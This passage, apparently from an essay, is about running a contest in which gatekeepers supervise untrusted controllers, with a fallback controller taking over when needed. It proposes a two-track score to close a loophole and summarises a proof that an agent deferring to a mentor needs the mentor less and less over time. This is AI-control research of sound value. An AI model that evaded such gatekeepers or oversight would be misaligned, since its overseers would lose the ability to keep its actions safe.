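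If teams could supply their own fallbacks, a team could submit a good controller and ignore the network entirely. If that controller had an S of 1.00 and a P of 0.85, its gain over the organisers' fallback would be 0.79, higher than Careful's, even though the gatekeeper never examined a proposal. The team would have built something useful without showing how to make an untrusted controller safe.

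A second track would measure the two skills separately. The organisers would run each team's fallback alone, then run it with the team's gatekeeper. The first result would measure the fallback, and the improvement from adding the gatekeeper would measure the gatekeeper. The team that ignored the network would score well on the first measure and zero on the second. Learning to Run a Power Network shows that two tracks are practical. Marot and colleagues report that the second track took little extra work to organise and that overall participation rose.

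### Deferring to a mentor less and less

If the controller often meets unfamiliar situations, a cautious gatekeeper may hand over to the fallback controller so often that it adds little. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that one kind of learning agent can defer to a trusted mentor whenever it is unsure, yet need the mentor less and less. The mentor corresponds to the fallback controller and can be a person or a trusted program.

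The agent predicts its future rewards by weighing every computable model of its world. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its models also allow a very bad reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent becomes confident that familiar behaviour will not lead to −L. When something unprecedented happens, it can no longer rule −L out, so its predicted value falls. If it falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over for a step.

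A large L makes the agent very cautious. If q is the probability that permanent disaster has begun, the predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·q, which reaches −1 when q is 2 ÷ (L + 1). With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

The expected number of these safety handovers, over the agent's whole existence, is at most

L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount on later rewards and w is the weight that the agent gave to the true model of its world at the start. The limit does not grow with time, so safety handovers take up a shrinking share of the agent's steps.

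The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it. A random handover starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. These handovers become rarer quite slowly. With γ at 0.9, they take up at most about 35% of the first million steps, 5% of the first billion and 0.7% of the first trillion. A contest with a few thousand steps per entry would be too short to show deferral becoming rare.

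In return, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause an event that a short enough program can recognise. If the mentors never cause a catastrophe of that type, neither will the agent. For an event that takes a program of K bits to recognise, L must be at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L and the limit on safety handovers, so 20 extra bits multiply both by about a million.

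Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent treats harmless novelties like dangerous ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. The mentors must also stay safe when they take over in situations the agent has created. The proof covers an agent built to defer, whereas a gatekeeper in a contest has to supervise a controller that may never detect its own uncertainty.

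Rare handovers also do not guarantee a high gain. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. An agent that only matched that mentor would meet this standard, but its gain over the mentor would be zero, however rarely it handed over.
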